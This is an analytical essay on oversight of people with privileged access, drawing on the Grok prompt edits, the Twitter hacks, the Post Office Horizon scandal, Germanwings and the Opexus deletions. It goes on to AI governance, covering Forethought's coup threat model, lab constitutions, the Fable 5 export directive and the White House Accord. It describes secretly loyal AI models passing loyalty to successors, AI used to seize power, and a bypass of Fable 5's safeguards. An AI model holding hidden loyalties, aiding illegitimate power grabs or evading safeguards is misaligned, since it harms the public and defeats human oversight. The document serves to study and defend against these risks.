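Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Its system prompt is a set of standing instructions that it receives before each conversation. In February 2025 an employee who could edit the prompt added an instruction to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

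Few companies would let a chatbot make that edit to its own prompt. A model might propose new wording, but a person would have to approve it.

xAI let users see the prompt, so they noticed the new line, and xAI removed it after they complained. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". In a sense it was, since users had reviewed the change quickly and xAI could easily undo it. But the employee had been able to make the change without anyone's agreement, and the new line was unusually easy to object to.

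Three months later somebody changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which made the change obvious to users. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it.

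Both edits changed the rules, but they seem to have taken about as much effort as correcting a spelling mistake on a web page. The employee who made the February edit may have seen it as a one-line fix for Grok's embarrassing answers rather than as a rule change.

### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

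A promise to publish an AI's instructions is the easiest kind to check. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users could argue about the instruction because they could read it, and they accused the company of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

That same week, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed an update to other code that had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and that xAI updated the public copy by hand. The copy people had been checking could therefore differ from the prompt Grok was using.

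xAI did publish its next corrections, according to Willison (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's ratings of AI companies, found in November that xAI was still regularly releasing the full text. In 2026, however, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems. Either xAI had stopped or he doesn't count it as a major lab. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh out of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but that ranking covers 37 indicators, so it is weak evidence about this one.

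In July, the faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Either the monitoring team did not notice the failure for most of that time or it lacked the authority to disable the chatbot.

The promise of extra checks is the hardest to judge because xAI did not specify what they were, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Even good checks might have missed the July failure if they covered only edits to the prompt itself, because the old instructions arrived through different code. A company that wants to keep rule changes in separate hands has to find every route instructions can take to the model.

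### A president's account and a bitcoin scam

Customer-support workers at Twitter (now X) had tools for suspending and deactivating accounts. On 2 November 2017, one of them deactivated President Donald Trump's account on their last day in the job. The account was offline for 11 minutes.

The worker, a contractor, later told TechCrunch that it had been a mistake. Somebody had reported the account near the end of the shift, and the contractor had started the process without expecting it to go through. A company that used software to handle such reports would probably have the software send any complaint about a head of state to a person. In this case a person was already handling the report, and the tool did not require a second person to be involved.

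Everyone on Twitter could see that the account was gone, so the company found out almost at once. It promised new safeguards but did not describe them.

The second case, in July 2020, was much larger. Callers pretending to be from Twitter's IT department persuaded four employees to hand over their logins, according to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*. The callers were outsiders, but they used the employees' access to Twitter's internal tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and others. They then promised followers that any bitcoin they sent would come back doubled. Twitter later found that the attackers had targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them.

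New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because some of the accounts belonged to cryptocurrency companies it regulates. In its report, quoted by IT World Canada, the department wrote that it was "surprising how easily the hackers were able to penetrate Twitter's network". Reuters had reported that, earlier that year, more than 1,000 employees and contractors had access to the tools.

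A rate limit, like the ones Google puts on its engineers, would have helped here. If the tools had allowed five login changes an hour, changing 130 accounts would have taken 26 hours. The attack was public within minutes of the first scam posts from famous accounts, so Twitter could have stopped it early. An automated support process that suddenly changed the login details of dozens of famous people ought to trigger an alarm as well.

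Dual authorization would have been less reliable than it sounds, because the attackers had more than one login. If any colleague could approve a change, the attackers could have requested it from one stolen account and approved it from another. The second approval has to come from a small group that uses separate credentials. The number of people who can request changes matters too. If one employee in a hundred would fall for such a call, a company that gives the tools to 1,000 people has about ten who would, while a group of 50 would probably have none.

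Twitter afterwards cut the number of people with access, though this slowed some of their work. The regulator wanted to go further and proposed designating large social media companies as "systemically important" and placing them under a dedicated regulator (Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, 2020).

The attackers did not take over Trump's account. The *New York Times* reported that Twitter had given it extra protection after earlier incidents. The company had apparently fixed the 2017 problem for the account that had embarrassed it, but not for other famous people's accounts.

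### Remote access to Post Office branches

The case that harmed users most involved engineers who were mostly trying to fix problems. From around 2000 the British Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to cover any losses for which the Post Office held them responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting.

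Fujitsu's support engineers could add, change or delete records in a branch's accounts from their own office. They used this access to correct data that the software had corrupted. At a 2010 meeting about a fault that affected about 40 branches, staff discussed the option of having Fujitsu write a new figure into each branch's account. A note of the meeting records the concern that this could raise questions of tampering, and that changing a branch's data without informing the branch could have "moral implications".

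A program that posts entries to a ledger ordinarily has to identify itself and mark corrections as corrections. Horizon's engineers did not have to do either. In the older version of the system, an entry that an engineer inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had made it, so subpostmasters who had to answer for a shortfall in court couldn't tell which entries were their own.

This took well over a decade to come out. The Post Office publicly denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, even after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described doing so to the BBC in 2015. About 550 claimants, led by Alan Bates, took the Post Office to court. Remote access was among the issues the judge had to decide, according to a summary published with the evidence of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused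 the shortfalls, according to the official copy of the judgment from the inquiry (2026). In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing them, and that Fujitsu could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

The public inquiry that followed heard that in January 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, had emailed colleagues to ask whether remote access was possible, and said she hoped it was not.

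Most of the changes that followed were for the victims. Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2024, and the government set up several compensation schemes. The inquiry's first report, in July 2025, linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal.

The engineers' access was reasonable in itself, because corrupted accounts need repair and a rule against all remote changes would have left some branches with wrong figures. But each repair should have been recorded under the engineer's name and visible to the branch. Both requirements could have applied to people and programs without slowing any repair much.

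### One pilot behind a locked door

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

Lubitz was authorized to be at the controls, and the lock worked as designed. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a pilot inside could keep out even someone who knew the emergency code, in case a hijacker had forced the code out of the crew.

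Software that plans a route has to keep the aircraft above the terrain, but the autopilot on this Airbus A320 accepted any altitude the pilot selected. The ground-warning system could only sound an alarm. On the flight over the Hudson, the same model's software had kept the captain from raising the nose too far, but it had no comparable rule against descending into a mountain. Some American fighter jets pull up automatically to avoid hitting the ground. That is harder to require of an airliner because every flight ends with a descent to the ground, and a false alarm at the wrong moment could cause an accident.

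Investigators recovered the cockpit voice recorder on the day of the crash, and a French prosecutor described the recording publicly two days later. The next day, the European Aviation Safety Agency advised airlines to keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually take the empty seat.

This is a weaker check than dual authorization because the attendant doesn't approve the pilot's actions and generally can't fly the plane. But the attendant can open the door and might notice that something is wrong.

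In 2016 the agency let airlines decide for themselves whether to keep the rule, after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped it. They argued that it made flights no safer, because swapping people in and out kept the door open for longer and gave a hijacker a better chance. The argument is plausible, because a pilot's murder-suicide is so rare that a precaution against it, taken several times on every flight, must add almost no risk to be worthwhile. But there are too few cases of either danger to compare them properly.

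European regulators relied more on finding pilots' psychological problems before takeoff. They required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to a support program. Investigators had found that a doctor referred Lubitz to a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash, but neither the doctor nor Lubitz had told the airline.

### The databases that went missing during a dismissal

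Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked as engineers for Opexus, a company that hosts records for US government agencies. They could open and alter databases belonging to several of its customers. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to hacking and fraud charges, some involving the State Department.

Muneeb and Sohaib misused their access at least twice. On 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database, and somebody then used it to open the complainant's email without permission, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. On 18 February the company fired both brothers in an online meeting after discovering Sohaib's conviction, but it did not cut off Muneeb's access first.

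Muneeb was back in the network five minutes after losing his job and deleted about 96 databases within an hour, according to the charges described in CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The Justice Department later said the deletions took several hours. An earlier investigation, reported in Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), counted just over 30 deleted databases and found that the deletions began during the meeting at which he was fired. Muneeb also copied 1,805 files to a USB drive.

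At the rate alleged in the charges, he deleted a database about every 38 seconds. AWS's speed limit on removing servers would be a good model for a rule here, because routine software has little reason to delete dozens of customers' databases in an afternoon. A tool could also hold each deletion for a day before making it final, which would have caused little trouble for anyone at Opexus with an honest reason to delete a database.

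The password needed a different safeguard. Well-designed systems store passwords only in a scrambled form that nobody can read back, so even an employee with the broadest access can't look one up.

Government staff noticed that two of Opexus's systems had stopped working, and some agencies had to tell people that their records requests were lost. The company told customers it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive information. The outside investigators' report on the copied files contradicted that claim, and experts at one affected agency criticized the company for making it. A later review is less useful if the organization under review also writes the summary.

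Opexus admitted to CyberScoop that it had handled the dismissals badly. It retrained its human resources staff and extended its background checks from seven years to ten. When the brothers joined in 2023 and 2024, their convictions were a year or two too old to appear in the seven-year checks. Neither change limits what an engineer who passes the checks can delete.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud on 15 April 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May, a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The court first set his sentencing for September, but the department's case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December.

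### Grievances and leftover access

The Akhters' deletions fit an old pattern. In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of 49 cases of insider sabotage between 1996 and 2002. The cases came from banking, government, telecommunications and other essential services. In each case, an insider had set out to harm an organization, its data or a person in it.

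Most of these people had held technical jobs with privileged access. In 92 percent of cases, something had gone wrong at work before the attack, most often the loss of the job. Fifty-nine percent were former employees at the time of the attack, and only 43 percent still had authorized access. The others used access that the organization had failed to close, such as an account they had secretly created or a password they shared with colleagues.

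Shared passwords may have been a problem at Opexus too. On the day of the dismissals, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. If that was true, disabling Muneeb's account would not have kept him out unless the company changed the shared password at the same time.

The study also found that most saboteurs had worried people at work with their behavior before the sabotage. But it covered only saboteurs, so it can't show how well such behavior predicts sabotage. Plenty of employees quarrel with their managers and never damage anything, and a company that cut off all of them would lose much of its staff and give the rest a grievance.

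Grok's February editor and Fujitsu's engineers, by contrast, had current access and no apparent wish to do harm. A company that guards only against angry former employees will miss people like them, and they may be more common than saboteurs.

Case reports can't show how much more common proper use is than misuse, because they begin with something going wrong. If 1,000 support workers each used Twitter's tools ten times a day for 250 working days, they would use them 2.5 million times a year, presumably almost always for routine tasks such as helping someone who had forgotten a password. One scandal in such a year could mean that misuse is extremely rare or that most of it never becomes public. Fujitsu surely also used its access to repair some accounts correctly, but nobody would have had much reason to publicize those repairs.

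Outsiders or the damage itself exposed every one of these cases. Twitter learned within minutes that the president's account was gone because the public could see it, while subpostmasters spent years trying to prove that somebody else could alter their accounts. This further distorts the picture by making internal review look worse than it may be, since misuse that a reviewer quietly catches in the first week doesn't lead to a court case or a headline.

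### Which remedy fits which case

Case reports are better at showing what would have stopped a particular act. They point to different remedies:

| Case | Remedy that fits best | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Separate rule-changing power | Instructions can reach the model by other routes |
| Trump's Twitter account, 2017 | Dual authorization | It slows the removal of a dangerous account |
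| Twitter takeovers, 2020 | Dual authorization by a small second group, with a speed limit | Attackers may deceive both groups |
| Fujitsu's remote access | Same rules for people and programs | A label on each change helps only if the branch can see it |
| Germanwings 9525 | A second person present | The second person usually cannot fly the plane |
| The Akhters' password search | Same rules for people and programs | It does not protect other personal data |
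| The Akhters' deletions | Prompt removal of access | It does nothing about current employees |

Holding overseers to the same rules as AI agents would have helped somewhat in more cases than the table suggests, since a speed limit would also have slowed the deletions at Opexus. But a speed limit would not have prevented either edit to Grok, because it can't stop someone from changing a single line of text. Only a rule that nobody may change the prompt alone would have prevented those edits, and that rule is already a separation of powers.

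Letting people act freely and reviewing their actions later worked tolerably well in two of the cases. xAI removed the February instruction, and Twitter restored the president's account in 11 minutes. In both cases, what the insider had done was visible to the public and easy to reverse. Review came too late for Lubitz's passengers, and it could not work for the subpostmasters while the record showed the wrong author. The Akhters went ahead even though they knew an investigation was likely.

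Only the Grok edits, then, turn mainly on the difference between acting and changing the rules. That may be because older control interfaces rarely gave ordinary staff so much power over the rules. A Twitter support worker could remove one account but could not change the policy on removals by typing a sentence. An employee with access to an agent's prompt can do exactly that, and will often have an honest reason for wanting to. (What the people at the top of a company can do with the same access is a separate problem.)

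Of all these remedies, promptly removing access burdens honest people the least. The employer only has to close a supervisor's accounts before the dismissal meeting begins and change any password the supervisor shared.

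## Who binds the people who can change the rules?

An employer can close a supervisor's accounts in a few minutes, but a chief executive's accounts are harder to close because the people who would have to do it work for the chief executive.

Somebody will always be able to change the rules, even if that power is separate from the power to act. This is tolerable at the shop, because an owner who sets a foolish refund limit mostly loses their own money. But whoever can change the rules at a company that makes AI models can change them for every customer's agent at once, and perhaps for the next model too.

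### The insiders at the top

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders are the insiders to worry about most. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, assesses the risk that one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

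The first check on people who can change the rules is their staff. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or tell a journalist. AI systems that obey only the leader could replace them. Suppose each of 300 employees has a 1 percent chance of exposing an illegal plan. If they decide independently, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of them exposes it. But 300 copies of one AI model will probably all make the same decision, so the chance could be as low as 1 percent. It could also be 99 percent if the developers trained the model to refuse and raise the alarm. The outcome therefore depends on whoever controls the training.

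A chief executive whose engineers were all obedient AI systems could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy some of them. The first systems might not have to break any rule. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers reject broader ethical limits as bad for productivity, so the company trains its AI engineers to follow every legal instruction. Those engineers would insert a secret loyalty if no law forbade it.

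Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give them better weapons, plans and hacking tools than anyone who tried to stop them. This is already partly the case. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic restricted access to keep the model from criminals, but restricting a dangerous model to a few people also concentrates power in their hands. Forethought proposes sharing such capabilities among several independent organizations, though each additional organization increases the risk of a leak.

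### Safeguards that a leader could remove

Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in the documents that define their models' behavior. AI systems used for research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Several independent groups should test whether models follow these rules, and auditors should look for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and their training code.

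The most demanding recommendation is for computer security that holds against senior executives, which extends the case for equal rules to the people most used to exemptions. An executive who wanted a copy of the model without its safeguards would have to pass the same checks as a junior engineer, with no power to waive them.

Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

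Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that one leader can't remove some of them, such as government oversight and contract terms that software enforces, and that others will be harder to remove if they impose little burden and people understand why they exist. It adds that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never consider one.

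Government oversight is a good safeguard against a chief executive but a much weaker one against a head of state, who may appoint the overseers. Some readers of the report also worried that leaders who took the danger seriously might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. A president could sincerely describe this as protection against a coup.

Other readers questioned whether preventing coups is the right priority. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and has a 20 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 20 percent. If a coup by a person would destroy only 10 percent of that value and remove the danger of an AI takeover, preventing the coup would increase the expected loss.

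The argument is weak where it assumes that a coup would remove the danger. Plotters have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and they can't recruit many people to watch those systems because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI has even a 20 percent chance of keeping the power it seized, the expected loss after a coup is 28 percent. The one-tenth figure is also a guess, and Davidson thinks that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI ruling it.

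Developers use models that follow every instruction for testing, but a leader could misuse them, which raises the question of why companies should make them at all. One plausible safeguard is to train them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

### What two companies tell their models

Anthropic trains its model Claude using a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave and why. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Where the people Claude works for disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic argues that this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not because it has any special wisdom.

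The word "official" excludes an engineer who retrains Claude without permission, and presumably a chief executive who bypasses the company's procedures. If Claude has strong evidence of unauthorized training, or of extreme misconduct in the official processes themselves, it should stop helping. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. It should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair and whether the people in power remain accountable and act openly.

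These rules would make Claude a poor accomplice, but they protect much less against someone who controls its training. Even after it has stopped helping, Claude should not lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining, so a leader who could not persuade it could train a replacement under a different constitution. Anthropic has a good reason for accepting this weakness, because a model that fought its makers whenever it judged them illegitimate might be mistaken or fooled by a forged document.

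OpenAI's Model Spec, which serves a similar purpose, ranks instructions by authority. Developers, users and even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override rules at the highest level, called root. Below them are rules that OpenAI can vary through system messages, then developers' instructions, then users'. Root rules come only from the Model Spec itself, so a developer who builds the shop's agent cannot remove one, but OpenAI can by publishing a new version.

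Each company can amend its own document without an outsider's consent, much as AgentCity's panel can amend the constitution it applies. Outsiders have more influence over who runs the companies. Anthropic created a trust in 2023 whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose members of its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive who weakens the rules if they find out and object.

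Publishing rules makes changes easier to detect. If a company deleted its rule against helping with coups, critics would notice within hours. But they can only compare published versions, and the Grok changes showed that a published prompt may differ from the one in use. It is even harder to check whether a company trained a model on its published text, because nobody can determine a model's rules by inspecting the model. That check requires access to the training records, which is one reason Forethought wants audits to cover them.

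### Ninety minutes' notice

A government can stop a company when its employees cannot. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a directive barring foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees, from accessing either model.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

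Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The Commerce Department often uses such letters for computer chips bound for China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

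Anthropic later explained that the government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

Anthropic complied, and agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It disputed that one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It also wanted any blocking power to come from a statute, with a fair and open process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but the letter contained no evidence to weigh against the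 company's tests.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The new terms also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. On June 30 the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

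The directive was a remarkably effective check on Anthropic's leaders. No executive there could remove it, and it took effect the same evening. But it was a poor example of restrained power, because one department imposed it on a single company and decided when to lift it. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the directive and that none had to. This did not meet Justice Jackson's standard that someone other than the user of an emergency power should control it.

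The staged return also shows how a stop can create exclusive access. For several days, only organizations the government had approved could use Mythos 5. There is no sign that anyone meant to misuse this arrangement, and it was sensible to let defenders of computer networks back in first. Still, a government that can withdraw a model from the public and return it to organizations it chooses has much of the control that Forethought warns about.

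The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, who traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Perez also notes that the president's executive order on advanced AI, from earlier that month, does not say who may order a company to halt a model. A company that doesn't know which officials can halt its model, or on what evidence, has a strong incentive to please all of them.

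### An auditor by the end of the year

In September the White House tried a gentler method. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should prevent them from hacking into other systems.
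2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some with the government's AI task force:

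| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on New Year's Eve and have no completed audit a year later without missing a deadline. The board committee's date is only a target. The companies set the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a standard that is too low.

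The first layer covers what models do. Mascellino's account of the four layers does not cover what executives may do to a model, such as ordering a version without safeguards or secretly changing its rules. An auditor who looked only for models that hack into other systems could miss both. The fourth layer comes closer to covering executives' conduct, because a board committee can question a chief executive and the auditor reports directly to the committee.

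Whether an auditor or a committee can bind the people who change the rules depends on who chooses its members. Since 2002, American law has made independent directors of listed companies responsible for hiring the financial auditor, because an auditor hired by managers may overlook bad news to keep the client. AI companies could easily copy this rule. Independent directors offer less protection where one person can replace them, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

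The government's role is also political. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the president can choose and dismiss its members, the board may restrain companies but not him.

### A guardian for every guardian

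The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. He was writing about husbands who have their wives watched, but the question has become a general objection to oversight. If supervisors can misuse their power, they need a manager to watch them. The manager then needs a chief executive, the chief executive a board, and the board a regulator. However many levels are added, the chain either never ends or ends with someone nobody watches.

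The objection is correct about a chain of overseers, but people can also watch one another, as Madison wanted the branches of government to do. A board can dismiss a chief executive, a regulator can stop the company, a court can overrule the regulator, legislators can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislators. Each of them can misuse some power, but none has final authority over everything, so no final guardian is necessary.

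The economist David Rahman worked out a version of this for workplaces in 2012. An employer occasionally and secretly asks a worker to do the job badly, then rewards the monitor for reporting it. A monitor who stops looking misses these cases and loses the reward, so nobody has to watch the monitor constantly. AI companies could test auditors similarly by planting a forbidden rule change for them to find. But an employer who wants the monitor to stay quiet can stop the tests, so someone outside the company should plant some of the changes.

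Mutual checks work only if the parties are reasonably independent. Suppose a chief executive needs both the board and the auditor to agree to a secret change to a model's rules. If each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the plan has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If the chief executive chose them both for their loyalty, the second may follow the first, and the chance rises to 10 percent or higher.

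Requiring several independent bodies to approve a change will block some good changes. If there are three bodies, and each wrongly rejects one good change in ten, about 27 percent of good changes fail. That may be acceptable for a rule against helping with coups, which should seldom change, but it would be much too high for an urgent safety fix. Companies therefore need a quicker route for changes that only tighten a model's limits. Those changes still need a review afterwards, because a tighter limit can also shut out honest users, as Fable 5's new classifier did.

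AI makes independence harder to keep. If a board, an auditor and a regulator all rely on the same model to read the records, a secret loyalty in that model could mislead all three. Using models from different companies would help, although those models may share blind spots. It would also help to keep some people who can read the records without AI and whose jobs do not depend on the leader they are checking.
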